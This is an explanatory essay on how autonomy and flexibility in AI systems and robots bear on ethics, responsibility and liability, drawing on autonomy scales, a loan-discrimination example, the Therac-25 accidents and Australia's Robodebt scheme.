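# Less Flexible and More Autonomous AI and Robots: What Autonomy Adds to Ethical and Social Concerns

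## What makes one system less flexible and another more autonomous?

The ethics of artificial intelligence and robotics is the branch of applied ethics that studies how people should build and use machines that make decisions or act on the physical world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey article by the philosopher Vincent Müller, dates the first publications on robot ethics to the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics to 2012. Many writers in the field hold that a machine with one fixed job raises few questions that product safety, professional duty and ordinary law do not already answer, while a flexible machine that acts on its own raises new ones, above all about who is responsible when it does harm and who controls it. Whether a machine raises new moral problems is separate from how much damage it does, since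 a device can injure many people without raising any.

A less flexible system is a machine or program that does one kind of task and whose rules or trained model stay fixed during use. A flexible system can take on many kinds of task, including ones its makers did not list in advance. A machine's autonomy is the degree to which it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing or approving each one. Autonomy in this sense does not imply free will or moral understanding. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal and tools, such as a browser or the ability to run code, and works through many steps by itself.

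### The engineer's autonomy and the philosopher's

In robotics, a system's autonomy is the degree to which it does a particular thing without human control. A driverless taxi steers and brakes autonomously, but the passenger chooses its destination and the operating company chooses the district. Philosophers more often use the word for something stronger, the self-government that makes someone a person and an appropriate target for praise and blame. We can say how much of the driving a taxi does without deciding whether it has autonomy in this stronger sense.

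In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Müller connects the two senses of autonomy by saying that responsibility implies autonomy, but not the reverse. Anyone who deserves blame for an act must have governed their own conduct, but a machine can have considerable technical autonomy without being something we could sensibly blame. We therefore can't infer "the car is at fault" from "the car decided to overtake", and it remains open which of the people involved with the car is at fault. Müller adds that technical autonomy is also a relation of power, so it raises questions about control and responsibility. In his view, more autonomy brings more risk, but higher productivity requires more autonomy, so development is heading towards more risk. He considers the issue "mainly one of risk and misuse, less of serious autonomy". Writers who believe in responsibility gaps (cases in which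 a machine does harm and no person can fairly answer for it) would call this view too calm.

Wheeler draws a similar line between kinds of machine in *Autonomy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI. Wheeler suggests that self-government, for a machine, means control over its own activity, in the way the Watt governor controls the speed of a steam engine. The artificial superintelligence that some people fear, whose own goals conflict with human ones, would need a very demanding form of autonomy. It would have to arrive at its own plan of life and revise that plan in the light of experience. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are autonomous in a milder sense, because people cede significant control to them but only within one domain. Wheeler thinks the milder kind is arguably the more pressing worry, because engineers are already building it.

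Wheeler also borrows a graded measure of autonomy from the philosopher Margaret Boden. A system is more autonomous the more its past experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, the more those mechanisms arise within the system instead of coming from an outside design, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler illustrates the second of these with Craig Reynolds's simulation of birds, in which flocks form and steer round obstacles although each bird follows just three local rules about distance and speed. A system's scores on all three give it a position in what Wheeler calls "autonomy space".

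Real machines can rank unexpectedly on the first axis. A lift that adjusts itself to how people use its building scores something. A taxi whose driving software stays the same between updates scores nothing while it is on the road, if we count its life from the day of delivery, but most people would call it far more autonomous than the lift. Boden's measure concerns where behaviour comes from, while the engineer's concerns how much a person still has to do. A machine can score high on one and low on the other, and both matter for questions about harm.

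### Five features that come apart

"Flexible" and "autonomous" cover at least five features of a system. The first is whether it does one kind of task or many. The second is whether its behaviour stays fixed after delivery or changes as it learns in use. Training before delivery does not count here, because a chess program may have learned from millions of games but play on the buyer's computer with a model that never changes. The third is whether its instructions list steps ("move the arm to this point, then close the gripper") or set a goal ("make this program pass its tests") and leave the steps to the machine. The fourth is the set of actions it can take, which may be limited to printing a number on a screen or extend to driving a car down a street. The fifth is how much a person checks what it does. Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, and "on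 the loop" when a person watches and can step in.

The table places six machines on these features. Products differ, and the entries describe typical ones.

| Machine | Range of tasks | Fixed or learned in use | Steps or goals | Actions it can take | How much a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding robot in a car factory | One | Fixed | Steps | Moves a torch along a set path inside a cage | Engineers approve the script beforehand; nobody approves each weld |
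| Surgical robot that follows a surgeon's hands | A family of operations | Fixed | Steps, moment by moment | Cuts, grips and stitches inside a patient | The surgeon directs every movement |
| Lift that learns traffic patterns | One | Learned in use | Goal: short waits | Moves between floors, opens and shuts doors | Nobody in normal running; inspectors visit at intervals |
| Chess program | One | Fixed | Goal: win the game | Displays a move | The player sees every move but does not approve it |
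| Driverless taxi | One | Fixed between updates | Goal: reach the destination | Steers, brakes and accelerates among other road users | Nobody in the car; remote staff can help |
| Coding agent | Many | Model fixed between updates; saved notes may change its behaviour | Goal, in ordinary language | Edits files, runs programs, sometimes changes live systems | Varies from approval of each command to a look at the finished work |

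A self-driving taxi is narrow but autonomous. It can only drive, and only where its operator has prepared it to, but it constantly makes choices about speed, lane and distance that no person approves, and a mistake can kill someone. It is just as easy to put a flexible model in a system that is neither flexible nor very autonomous. For example, a company can take a general language model that is able to write software or discuss medieval law, connect it only to four electronic trays, and have it sort incoming letters while a clerk checks every decision.

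The welding robot has little autonomy, even though it can run through a night shift with nobody near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes typical industrial robots as following completely defined scripts, with minimal sensory input and no learning, in an environment that people control as tightly as they can. An engineer chose each movement of the torch in advance when writing the script. The definition of autonomy therefore has to include choosing actions as well as carrying them out, because a measure that counted only hours without an operator would rate this robot highly autonomous. The distinction also matters after an accident, when investigators can find the line of the script that moved the arm and the engineer who wrote it.

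More autonomous machines are not necessarily more dangerous either. Of the six machines, the surgical robot takes some of the most dangerous actions but has almost no autonomy. The lift is the clearest example of a machine that learns while in use, yet it has one of the smallest sets of actions. Philosophers have used such a lift to pose a puzzle about blame.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that "agent" has no standard definition and sorts the ways of evaluating agents under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). The first four correspond well enough to columns of the table, but the table has no column for temporal coherence, which matters mainly for agents that work for a long time. Lassiter and Bent have no heading for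 the range of tasks, the feature on which the claim about less flexible systems most depends.

Using the word "agent" loosely causes practical problems. In defining agents, OpenAI stresses that they accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which Shome and colleagues found that users were unsure what an agent could do and when they had to take over from it. Some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

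### Five roles for the user

How much a person checks is probably the feature that a developer can change most easily. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's remaining role. They take one imaginary agent through the levels to show that the model, the tools and the request can stay the same while that role changes. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

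At level 1, the user is an **operator** who plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine and snippets of code when they load a dataset into an editor, but it carries out a task only when the user calls on it or accepts a suggestion. At level 2, the user is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a plan, the user rewrites it, and they divide the work. For example, the agent might read and summarise reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. If the agent starts citing references that do not exist, the user can immediately take over that part.

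At level 3, the user becomes a **consultant**. The agent leads the planning and work over long periods and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge. The user can pause the agent, comment on its document and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit the output directly. At level 4, the user is an **approver**, and the agent involves them only before consequential actions. At level 5, the user is an **observer**, who watches and has little control beyond an emergency stop.

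Some of the four moves from one level to the next take more control from the user than others. Moving from collaborator to consultant can take away the user's power to step in and do the task directly, and moving from approver to observer takes away the veto. The other two changes are more gradual. A developer who advertises a system as "one level more autonomous" may therefore be describing a small convenience or a serious loss of control.

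Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI system. An agent that asks its user's permission before every action has low autonomy on their scale, even when the user is a program and no person reads the exchange. This definition is sensible for engineers who connect agents to one another, but it means that a chain made up entirely of low-autonomy agents could run without any human check. An overseer would therefore need to know the autonomy level of the whole chain as well as that of each agent.

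Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" broadly, to mean whatever prompts an action. In practice, agency depends mostly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent that has many tools but constantly stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

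Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, turn this second notion into a separate scale, which makes the table's column on actions more exact. The lowest level is a model that can only reason over the text it is given. The levels above it are, in order, agents with safe local tools, agents that can read outside sources, agents that can write drafts and pending records, and agents that can make payments or submit final filings. The top two levels differ in how hard their actions are to undo. Safin and Balta insist that this difficulty does not depend on who authorised the action, so a payment that a manager approved is as hard to recall as one that nobody approved.

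Using two scales makes the mixed cases easy to describe. Safin and Balta's "Supertool" can update official records or dispatch formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step. Their "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, where a human supervisor reads them and watches for exceptions, but it cannot alter official records. They consider both workable in regulated settings. They consider the hardest system to deploy to be an agent that is high on both scales, which files contracts from start to finish while a person merely watches. A person who checks less also corrects fewer errors, they argue, so the system's actions have to stay within what the model can do reliably alone. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning and worked examples. Their diagram of the trade-off is a sketch, and they assume no formal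 relationship between the two scales.

### What a system can do and what it may do

Ability and authority are different things in a large organisation. An engineer may be able to negotiate a contract and still need a manager's signature. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this distinction to AI by rating each system on two scales. One scale, C1 to C5, records what the system can technically do, from returning a result on request to running an entire operation. The other, A1 to A5, records what the organisation allows it to do. The permission levels are nicknamed after the human's part: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off.

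The capability rating sets the highest permission level a system can be given. Within that limit, reviewers choose a level at which they find the risk acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the system's actions and who would be accountable for them. If they cannot accept the risk even at A1, the organisation should redesign the system before using it. Reversibility matters a great deal in this decision. A coding agent that commits changes to a source repository is tolerable at A3 because somebody can restore the earlier version. A3 is harder to justify for an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where the effects may be impossible to undo. The company rated its own data-engineering agent high on capability but deliberately held it to a lower permission level. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and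 A3.

They also describe how failures change as permission grows. At A3 the failure is a wrong action, which a supervisor may still catch and reverse. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but not the steps, so a failure more often comes from a bad specification. At A5 the organisation has delegated the decisions themselves, so failures come from policy and governance. With each level, anyone looking for the person at fault has to look further back in time and higher up in the organisation.

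The two schemes disagree about whether a system with little capability can act autonomously. Feng and colleagues allow that it can on simple, well-scoped tasks. In the ExxonMobil scheme, a C1 system can have no permission above A1, where a human is hands-on and requests each task, and the examples of C1 include "isolated manufacturing systems". Feng and colleagues' account fits the night-shift welding robot better, because its script and cage make it acceptable to leave the robot unsupervised, and greater capability would not make that any more acceptable. The ExxonMobil limit makes more sense for AI agents, which meet inputs that nobody has scripted.

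Such agents have quickly become more capable. Their capability is also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a skilled human's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers time human experts on each task, fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom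 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026); on the original plot, the length of task that leading models could complete had doubled every four months.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might get through many hours' worth of a human programmer's work before its supervisor next looks at the screen. The horizon also does not apply to every kind of work. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A success rate of one in two is evidence of capability, but few organisations would accept it as grounds for permission, however long the task.

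### Causes, blame and liability

Suppose a driverless taxi brakes late on a wet road and hits a cyclist. The taxi is causally responsible, along with the rain, the braking software and perhaps the cyclist's own swerve. Anything that is one of the causes is causally responsible, even the rain. To be morally responsible is to be a proper target of blame or praise. Philosophers usually think this requires that the agent knew, or was in a position to know, what they were doing, and had control over it.

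Müller writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a full moral agent must also be able to act on reasons and to feel suffering or joy. He finds it tempting to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, because it cannot reflect on its values or change them. A thinner notion of agency counts anything that does something as an agent. James Moor's classification, which Müller also describes, counts a safe autopilot as an "implicit" ethical agent, while a full ethical agent, such as an average adult human, can make ethical judgements and justify them. The taxi, like the autopilot, is an implicit agent that can do harm or avoid it, but blaming it achieves nothing.

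So we look for responsible people instead, using the same two conditions. An engineer who knew that the sensors performed badly in rain and released the software anyway meets both. A remote supervisor watching forty cars on one screen may meet neither. Müller observes that in ordinary driving, the car maker is responsible for the technical safety of the car, the driver for the driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the state of the roads. If there is no driver, it is not obvious who is responsible for the driving.

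The five features affect the two conditions differently. A wide range of tasks, learning during use, and instructions that name only a goal all make it harder to know in advance what a system will do. Less checking weakens control. The set of available actions mostly determines how bad the outcome can be. This is why the surgical robot is dangerous but morally rather simple, because a surgeon who knows what is happening controls the instrument the whole time.

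Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or answer for it, and it can exist without moral blame. In many legal systems, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by a defective part even if nobody at the firm was careless. A business can be liable in this way even though it has no mind to blame. Legislators can also move liability from one party to another, as some have begun to do for cars at different levels of driving automation. A court can therefore decide who pays for the cyclist's injuries without deciding whether anyone is morally to blame.

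## Why are fixed, single-purpose systems said to raise few new ethical questions?

A factory that installs a welding robot already has duties towards people who work near its presses and saws. It has to keep them out of the way of moving parts, train them and repair faults. The robot gives the factory one more machine to which those duties apply. Many writers think the same is true of fixed, single-purpose systems in general, and their argument has five steps:

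1. The system does one job, and its makers know what that job is.
2. Engineers can therefore list the ways it might hurt someone, and test for them before anyone uses it.
3. People chose the rules it follows, or direct its movements as it works, so its behaviour goes back to somebody's decision.
4. Makers, operators and professional bodies already have duties that cover accidents and misuse of this kind.
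5. So nobody needs a new moral principle to judge such a system.

When people know a system's job and have a list of its dangers, they have the knowledge that moral responsibility usually requires, and they have control because they choose the rules. The claim about existing duties, by contrast, depends on institutions, so it could be true of hospitals in one country and false of banks in another. These points do not imply that the machines are safe.

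### The robot arm, the sofa and the surgeon

The best-known short statement of the argument is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They write that designing a robot arm to avoid crushing people is "no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa". In their view, the arm poses new programming problems but no new ethical ones.

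In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller counts something as a problem for ethics only if it is unclear what the ethical thing to do is. This helps explain why the comparison is convincing. The criterion excludes fraud and murder, which are plainly wrong. A factory arm clearly should not crush a passer-by, so the difficulty is in building a sensor that detects the person in time. A sofa maker might face a harder choice if the flame retardant were itself slightly toxic, but makers of medicines and paints have long had to weigh one risk against another in the same way.

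Surgical robots are a harder case because they cut into people and can't be caged off from them. A 2016 European Parliament report on civil law rules for robotics placed them in a "master/slave" category, since the surgical team or surgeon stays in control, but still insisted that the European Union had to consider them, particularly their safety and the training of surgeons. The philosopher Paula Boddington replied in 2017 that surgical robots do deserve attention, but that the report gave no reason to think medicine's existing scrutiny was inadequate. Laws and professional regulators already cover medical devices and surgeons' training, and patients' groups take an active interest. Boddington considered the robots' lack of autonomy relevant to this conclusion.

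Boddington's argument is about the burden of proof, so evidence could overturn it. Suppose investigators found that hospitals were letting surgeons operate after a single afternoon's practice on the machine. That would be a scandal, and regulators might require more training, but it wouldn't change anyone's idea of what a surgeon owes a patient.

American regulators have fitted both machines into existing categories. Calo (2015) points out in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* that the workplace safety agency issued directives on industrial robots as early as 1987, and that the Food and Drug Administration approves robots for medical use.

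### What would make a question new?

Whether fixed, single-purpose systems raise few new ethical questions depends on what "new" means. Philosophers of computing began to argue about this in the 1980s, when they had to justify their field. Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), held that a typical problem in computer ethics begins with a policy vacuum. Computers let people do things they could not do before, and either no policy covers the new choices or the existing policies seem inadequate.

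There is often a conceptual vacuum too. For example, people who wanted to protect computer programs had to decide what a program was. Copyright seemed appropriate if the program was the expression of an idea, and a patent if it was a process. By contrast, if a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, everyone understands what the burglar did and which laws apply. Moor leaves that case to general law and ethics.

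Moor traced the policy vacuums to what he called the logical malleability of computers. People can shape a computer to do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations, so its possible uses seem limitless. This gives some support to the argument about fixed systems. A robot arm's controller is a computer, but its makers have already shaped it for one job, so the factory is unlikely to find an unexpected use for it that no policy covers.

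However, two of Moor's own examples are evidence against the argument. Computers had counted votes for years, which is a very narrow task. Then, in the 1984 American presidential election, television networks used computers to project the result and announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor thought the important question had shifted from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is.

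The other example is SABRE, a flight reservation service that American Airlines promoted. It sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights even when a better one was available, and Braniff, a competitor that went bankrupt for a time, sued. Even an impartial programmer would have had to decide what order to list flights in and how many to show at once, and users might never have noticed those decisions. SABRE had one purpose and negligible autonomy, but it became morally interesting because people relied on it for advice about which flight to take.

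In *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, Maner (1996) tried to show that some issues are unique to computing. Computers play an essential part in these issues, which depend on some unique property of computers and would not have arisen without them, or at least not in their present form. He considered an issue unique if no other kind of machine provided a satisfactory analogy, one that lets us transfer our moral intuitions easily.

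One of Maner's examples is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that broke down on 19 September 1989. The system counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the total in a 16-bit word, which could hold nothing above 32,767. When the count reached 32,768, the whole system collapsed, and staff had to work by hand for a long time. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but it goes back to zero and the car keeps moving. Maner concluded that we have no analogy with a similarly catastrophic failure. However, a power cut seems to be a good analogy. One failed transformer can stop most of the equipment in a hospital, and our intuition that the managers should have prepared for this transfers easily to the computer failure.

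Another of Maner's examples better supports the argument about fixed systems. He thinks we have a duty to adapt computers so that a paralysed person can operate one with head movements, but no comparable duty to adapt bicycles, because they are so much harder to adapt. He argues that the obligation becomes more general as the machine does. If so, a machine with one fixed job should bring fewer such obligations, since people can reasonably expect it to do less.

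*Is Computer Ethics Unique?* states in its abstract that some issues are unique because they "inherit the unique properties of the technology". In 2002 the philosopher Herman Tavani argued that the debate confuses unique features of a technology with unique ethical issues. According to a course handout from WelTec, a New Zealand institute of technology, he considers it a fallacy to infer the second from the first. The hospital's overflowing counter is an example, because failing to prepare for a breakdown is not peculiar to computers, even though sixteen-bit words are.

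Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, found that none of Maner's cases was uncontroversially unique. They thought it would be very surprising if any significant moral issue belonged entirely to one area of life. But they also judged the issues novel enough to make standard theories, such as utilitarianism, an inadequate foundation for computer ethics. People can therefore agree that none of these issues is unique and still disagree about how novel they are.

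Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, proposed treating computer-ethical issues as new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve familiar ideas, such as privacy, harm and responsibility, but the technology adds some feature that makes the familiar rules hard to apply. How private an email should be depends on whether we treat it more like a postcard, a letter or a telephone call, and someone has to choose. Johnson adds that such choices partly determine what the new thing is. For example, policymakers helped define software by deciding that copyright applied to it. In her view, none of this requires a new ethical theory.

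If Johnson is right that computing as a whole needs no new principle, then saying that fixed systems need none doesn't distinguish them from flexible ones. A better test is whether people who know the facts can work out from existing duties what they should do. They can with the robot arm, but with early software, people could know exactly how a program worked and still have no idea who, if anyone, owned it.

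### Railways, radio and the law of the horse

Lawyers had a similar dispute about the early internet. Some scholars thought that no existing legal system could govern it, while the American judge Frank Easterbrook thought that "internet law" made as little sense as a "law of the horse". Many cases involve horses, because people sell them and get kicked by them, but a course that collected those cases would miss the principles that matter.

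Calo takes a position between these two. He considers a technology exceptional if its arrival in ordinary life requires systematic change to the law or legal institutions to preserve, or if necessary replace, an existing balance of values. A few small changes in the law aren't enough. His candidates include the railway, which arguably sped up the adoption of negligence as a measure of liability, and radio, for which the United States created a new federal commission. He also includes the smallpox vaccine, because the need to distribute it helped build the modern administrative state.

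None of these technologies had any autonomy. A vaccine does one job and makes no decisions, but it is still exceptional by Calo's test. A simple technology can therefore force large changes in the law, perhaps because so many people use it or because the state has to organise its distribution. The argument about fixed systems is stronger when applied to one machine at a time. Calo expects robots to be exceptional partly because of what he calls emergence, meaning that they accomplish tasks in ways nobody anticipated. Emergence would strain the rules in injury cases that depend on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, whereas a welding robot that repeats a script would not.

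Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replied that technologies have no "essential qualities" for lawyers to list. Thirty years earlier, people might have said that a mobile phone's essential feature was making calls away from home, but that is no longer its main use. Even physical injury, which Calo treats as central to robotics, stands out to lawyers partly because American judges had already restricted liability for purely economic losses from digital technology.

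Balkin recommends asking which features of social life a technology brings to the foreground. If he is right, we have to know what people are using a system for, as well as inspect the system itself, to find out whether it raises new questions. This applies even to a simple system whose makers have completely fixed its behaviour.

### A loan model that never sees race

Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves limit the sofa comparison. They write that when an algorithm takes over mental work with a social side, it "inherits the social requirements". Their example is an imaginary bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank answers that discrimination is impossible because it deliberately hides applicants' race from the algorithm. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily,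 and in a test with ten real applicants whom a separate human panel judged equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

Even ten applicants can be enough to suggest that an algorithm isn't choosing at random. If five were white and five black, an algorithm that picked five at random would choose all five white applicants only once in 252 attempts, on average. One possible explanation, according to the chapter, is that the algorithm uses the addresses of people who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas.

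Suppose, for example, that 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants come from one poor district, and that the model approves 30% of applicants from that district and 70% of everyone else. It then approves 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38% of black applicants and 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62% of white applicants. Yet black and white applicants from the same district have the same chance of approval, and the model has no record of anyone's race.

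This model counts as a less flexible system because it does one kind of task and nothing in the story requires it to change while the bank uses it. The approval rate could fall because different people started applying, or because the bank installed new versions of the model. If the five-step argument covered every fixed, single-purpose system, it would cover this one.

The model does one job, and the bank knew what that job was. But "recommend which applications to approve" leaves out part of what a good loan officer does, such as treating similar people alike and being able to tell someone why the bank refused them.

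The bank had also thought of the danger of discrimination and hid race from the model, but this failed because addresses carried some of the same information. It could have compared approval rates for black and white applicants with similar finances, but it would have needed a record of their race, kept separately from the model. The danger was therefore foreseeable and possible to test for, provided somebody realised that hiding race was not enough.

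Physical systems can go wrong in a similar way. Moor describes the simulator that trained operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Its programmers had not made it produce several independent malfunctions at once, which is what the operators faced in the 1979 accident. Once the cause was known, there was little to argue about, and programmers soon corrected the simulator. The people in the bank's lawsuit, by contrast, could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it had treated the applicant fairly.

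The claim that people chose the rules fails most clearly. Bank staff presumably chose the training data and the goal, but nobody wrote a rule about poor districts. If the model is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of explicit questions, an auditor may be able to find the rule by reading the tree. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if the model is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to discover why, or even how, it is sorting people by race.

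Existing duties only partly cover the case. Racial discrimination in lending was wrong before banks had computers, and the applicant in the story can sue. But a manager could question a human loan officer, and a court could cross-examine one. If nobody at the bank knows why an applicant was rejected, a duty to give reasons does little to help that applicant.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention other requirements that come with work of this kind. One is predictability, which is why judges follow precedent even when they could think of a better rule. People need to know how a court will treat a contract before they sign it. Another is resistance to manipulation. A system that scans luggage for weapons has to recognise a pistol even if a smuggler packs it beside an object shaped to confuse the scanner.

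The case still requires no new principle, at least in Johnson's sense, because the principle that lenders should treat races equally is an old one. But it does contain a conceptual vacuum of the kind Moor described. The bank takes deciding without regard to race to mean that the model never receives race as an input, while the applicant takes it to mean that equally qualified black and white people get loans equally often. We couldn't determine which of these the bank owed its applicants by learning more about how the model works.

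### Autonomy or the kind of decision?

The model only recommends, so its autonomy can't be blamed for all this. Suppose the bank has a clerk read every file and sign every decision. A careless clerk would approve whatever the model recommended, and we could fairly say that the model was more autonomous in practice than on paper. But a careful clerk might do no better, because each refusal could look reasonable on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them.

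Suppose the bank replaces the trained model with a points table that a manager wrote by hand, which deducts points for certain addresses. An auditor could find that rule in minutes, but the bank and the applicant would still disagree about whether it is fair to count someone's old address against them. American lenders and their customers had that dispute long before machine learning, over redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

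Finally, suppose we use the trained model to sort tomatoes by ripeness instead. It may rely on a cue that nobody at the packing plant understands, and it may run all night without supervision. It is now more autonomous than the loan model and just as hard to explain, but it isn't making decisions about people, so nobody is owed an explanation. If it sorts badly, the plant loses money and adjusts it.

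The loan model is different because the bank has handed over a decision about what people may have, and such decisions need to be fair and explainable. Those requirements would apply without machine learning, but machine learning makes them harder to meet. Some systems, such as ticket barriers, meet them easily. A barrier does work that an inspector used to do and can keep someone off a train, but its rule is public and the person it stops can usually see why.

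Balkin calls this kind of replacement the substitution effect. People substitute a machine for a human being, but only for certain purposes, so it becomes what he calls a "special-purpose" human being. The bank's model takes over the loan officer's job of weighing applications, but not the job of explaining to a customer over the phone why the bank said no.

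## How much harm do fixed, single-purpose systems do?

The argument that fixed, single-purpose systems raise few new ethical questions does not show that they are safe. A blocked fire exit raises no new ethical question either, but it can kill half a theatre audience. Even a familiar problem is severe if it hurts many people, or hurts a few very badly, and the damage cannot be undone.

### The Therac-25

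The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which the Canadian government owned. AECL installed eleven in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

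The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumours, magnets spread an electron beam over the tissue. For deeper ones, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target and produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The basic hazard of such a machine is firing the strong beam while the turntable is in the wrong position. Makers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, and AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits. In the Therac-25, AECL left much of this protection to software.

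On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. It was a common slip, because most treatments used X-rays. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and because of a programming error it registered corrections only during the first part of that time. One part of the program therefore positioned the turntable for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and the program did not check whether the two matched.

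The screen showed a dose far below the prescribed one and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator pressed a key to continue, as she normally did when the machine paused. Operators were used to harmless stoppages; a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days. The patient was getting up to find help when the second burst hit him. His doctors had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of radiation dose, but simulations later suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, and a second man received a fatal overdose.

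A third man, in Yakima, Washington, died of complications from an overdose in 1987, although he already had terminal cancer. In Marietta, Georgia, a woman lost a breast and the use of her arm. When she told the technician that the machine had burned her, the technician said that was impossible.

AECL gave similar answers for almost a year. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a faulty switch. They modified the switch system and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". Canadian regulators asked the company to make the machine shut down fully after certain dose errors, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press the key to continue from five to three. When the Yakima hospital reported an earlier injury, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have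 caused it. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although Leveson and Turner point out that it already knew about the Hamilton accident.

Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, eventually found the cause by working with the operator to recreate her keystrokes and practising until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 whenever he wanted. The machine would make the same mistake whenever it received the same keystrokes at the same speed, and it had not learned or adapted to its patients.

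AECL then wrote to its customers, telling them to remove the cap from the cursor key and tape over the contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the danger, and declared the machine defective. The company was still revising its plan for repairs when a different software error caused the last Yakima accident.

Everyone involved knew in 1985 that a company selling a dangerous machine should test it, investigate injuries and warn its customers, so none of this required a new moral principle. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had explicitly left out programming errors, and it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion without justifying the number. The five-step argument for treating fixed systems as ethically simple includes the premise that engineers can list a machine's dangers and test for them,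 but that doesn't mean they will.

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error. At a training centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived, because beginners edited their entries in unusual ways. Independent circuits cut off the beam each time, so the error was only a nuisance. AECL had decided not to duplicate those circuits in the Therac-25, where the same error killed patients. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson warned that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

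### How averaging creates a debt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It began in 2015, and the government stopped using its central method in 2019. Like the loan model that doesn't use race as an input, it applied a fixed procedure to people's money, but its arithmetic was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office has a figure for the whole year. The scheme divided that figure into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with what the person had reported.

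Suppose, for simplicity, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student earns $1,600 in each of 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13 fortnights of the year, she earns nothing and correctly receives $500 each time. Her earnings for the year are 13 × $1,600 = $20,800, which averages $800 a fortnight.

Someone who earned $800 in a fortnight would be entitled to $500 − 0.5 × ($800 − $100) = $150. The calculation therefore treats her as overpaid by $350 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit. It gives her a debt of $4,550, although she reported everything accurately and owes nothing.

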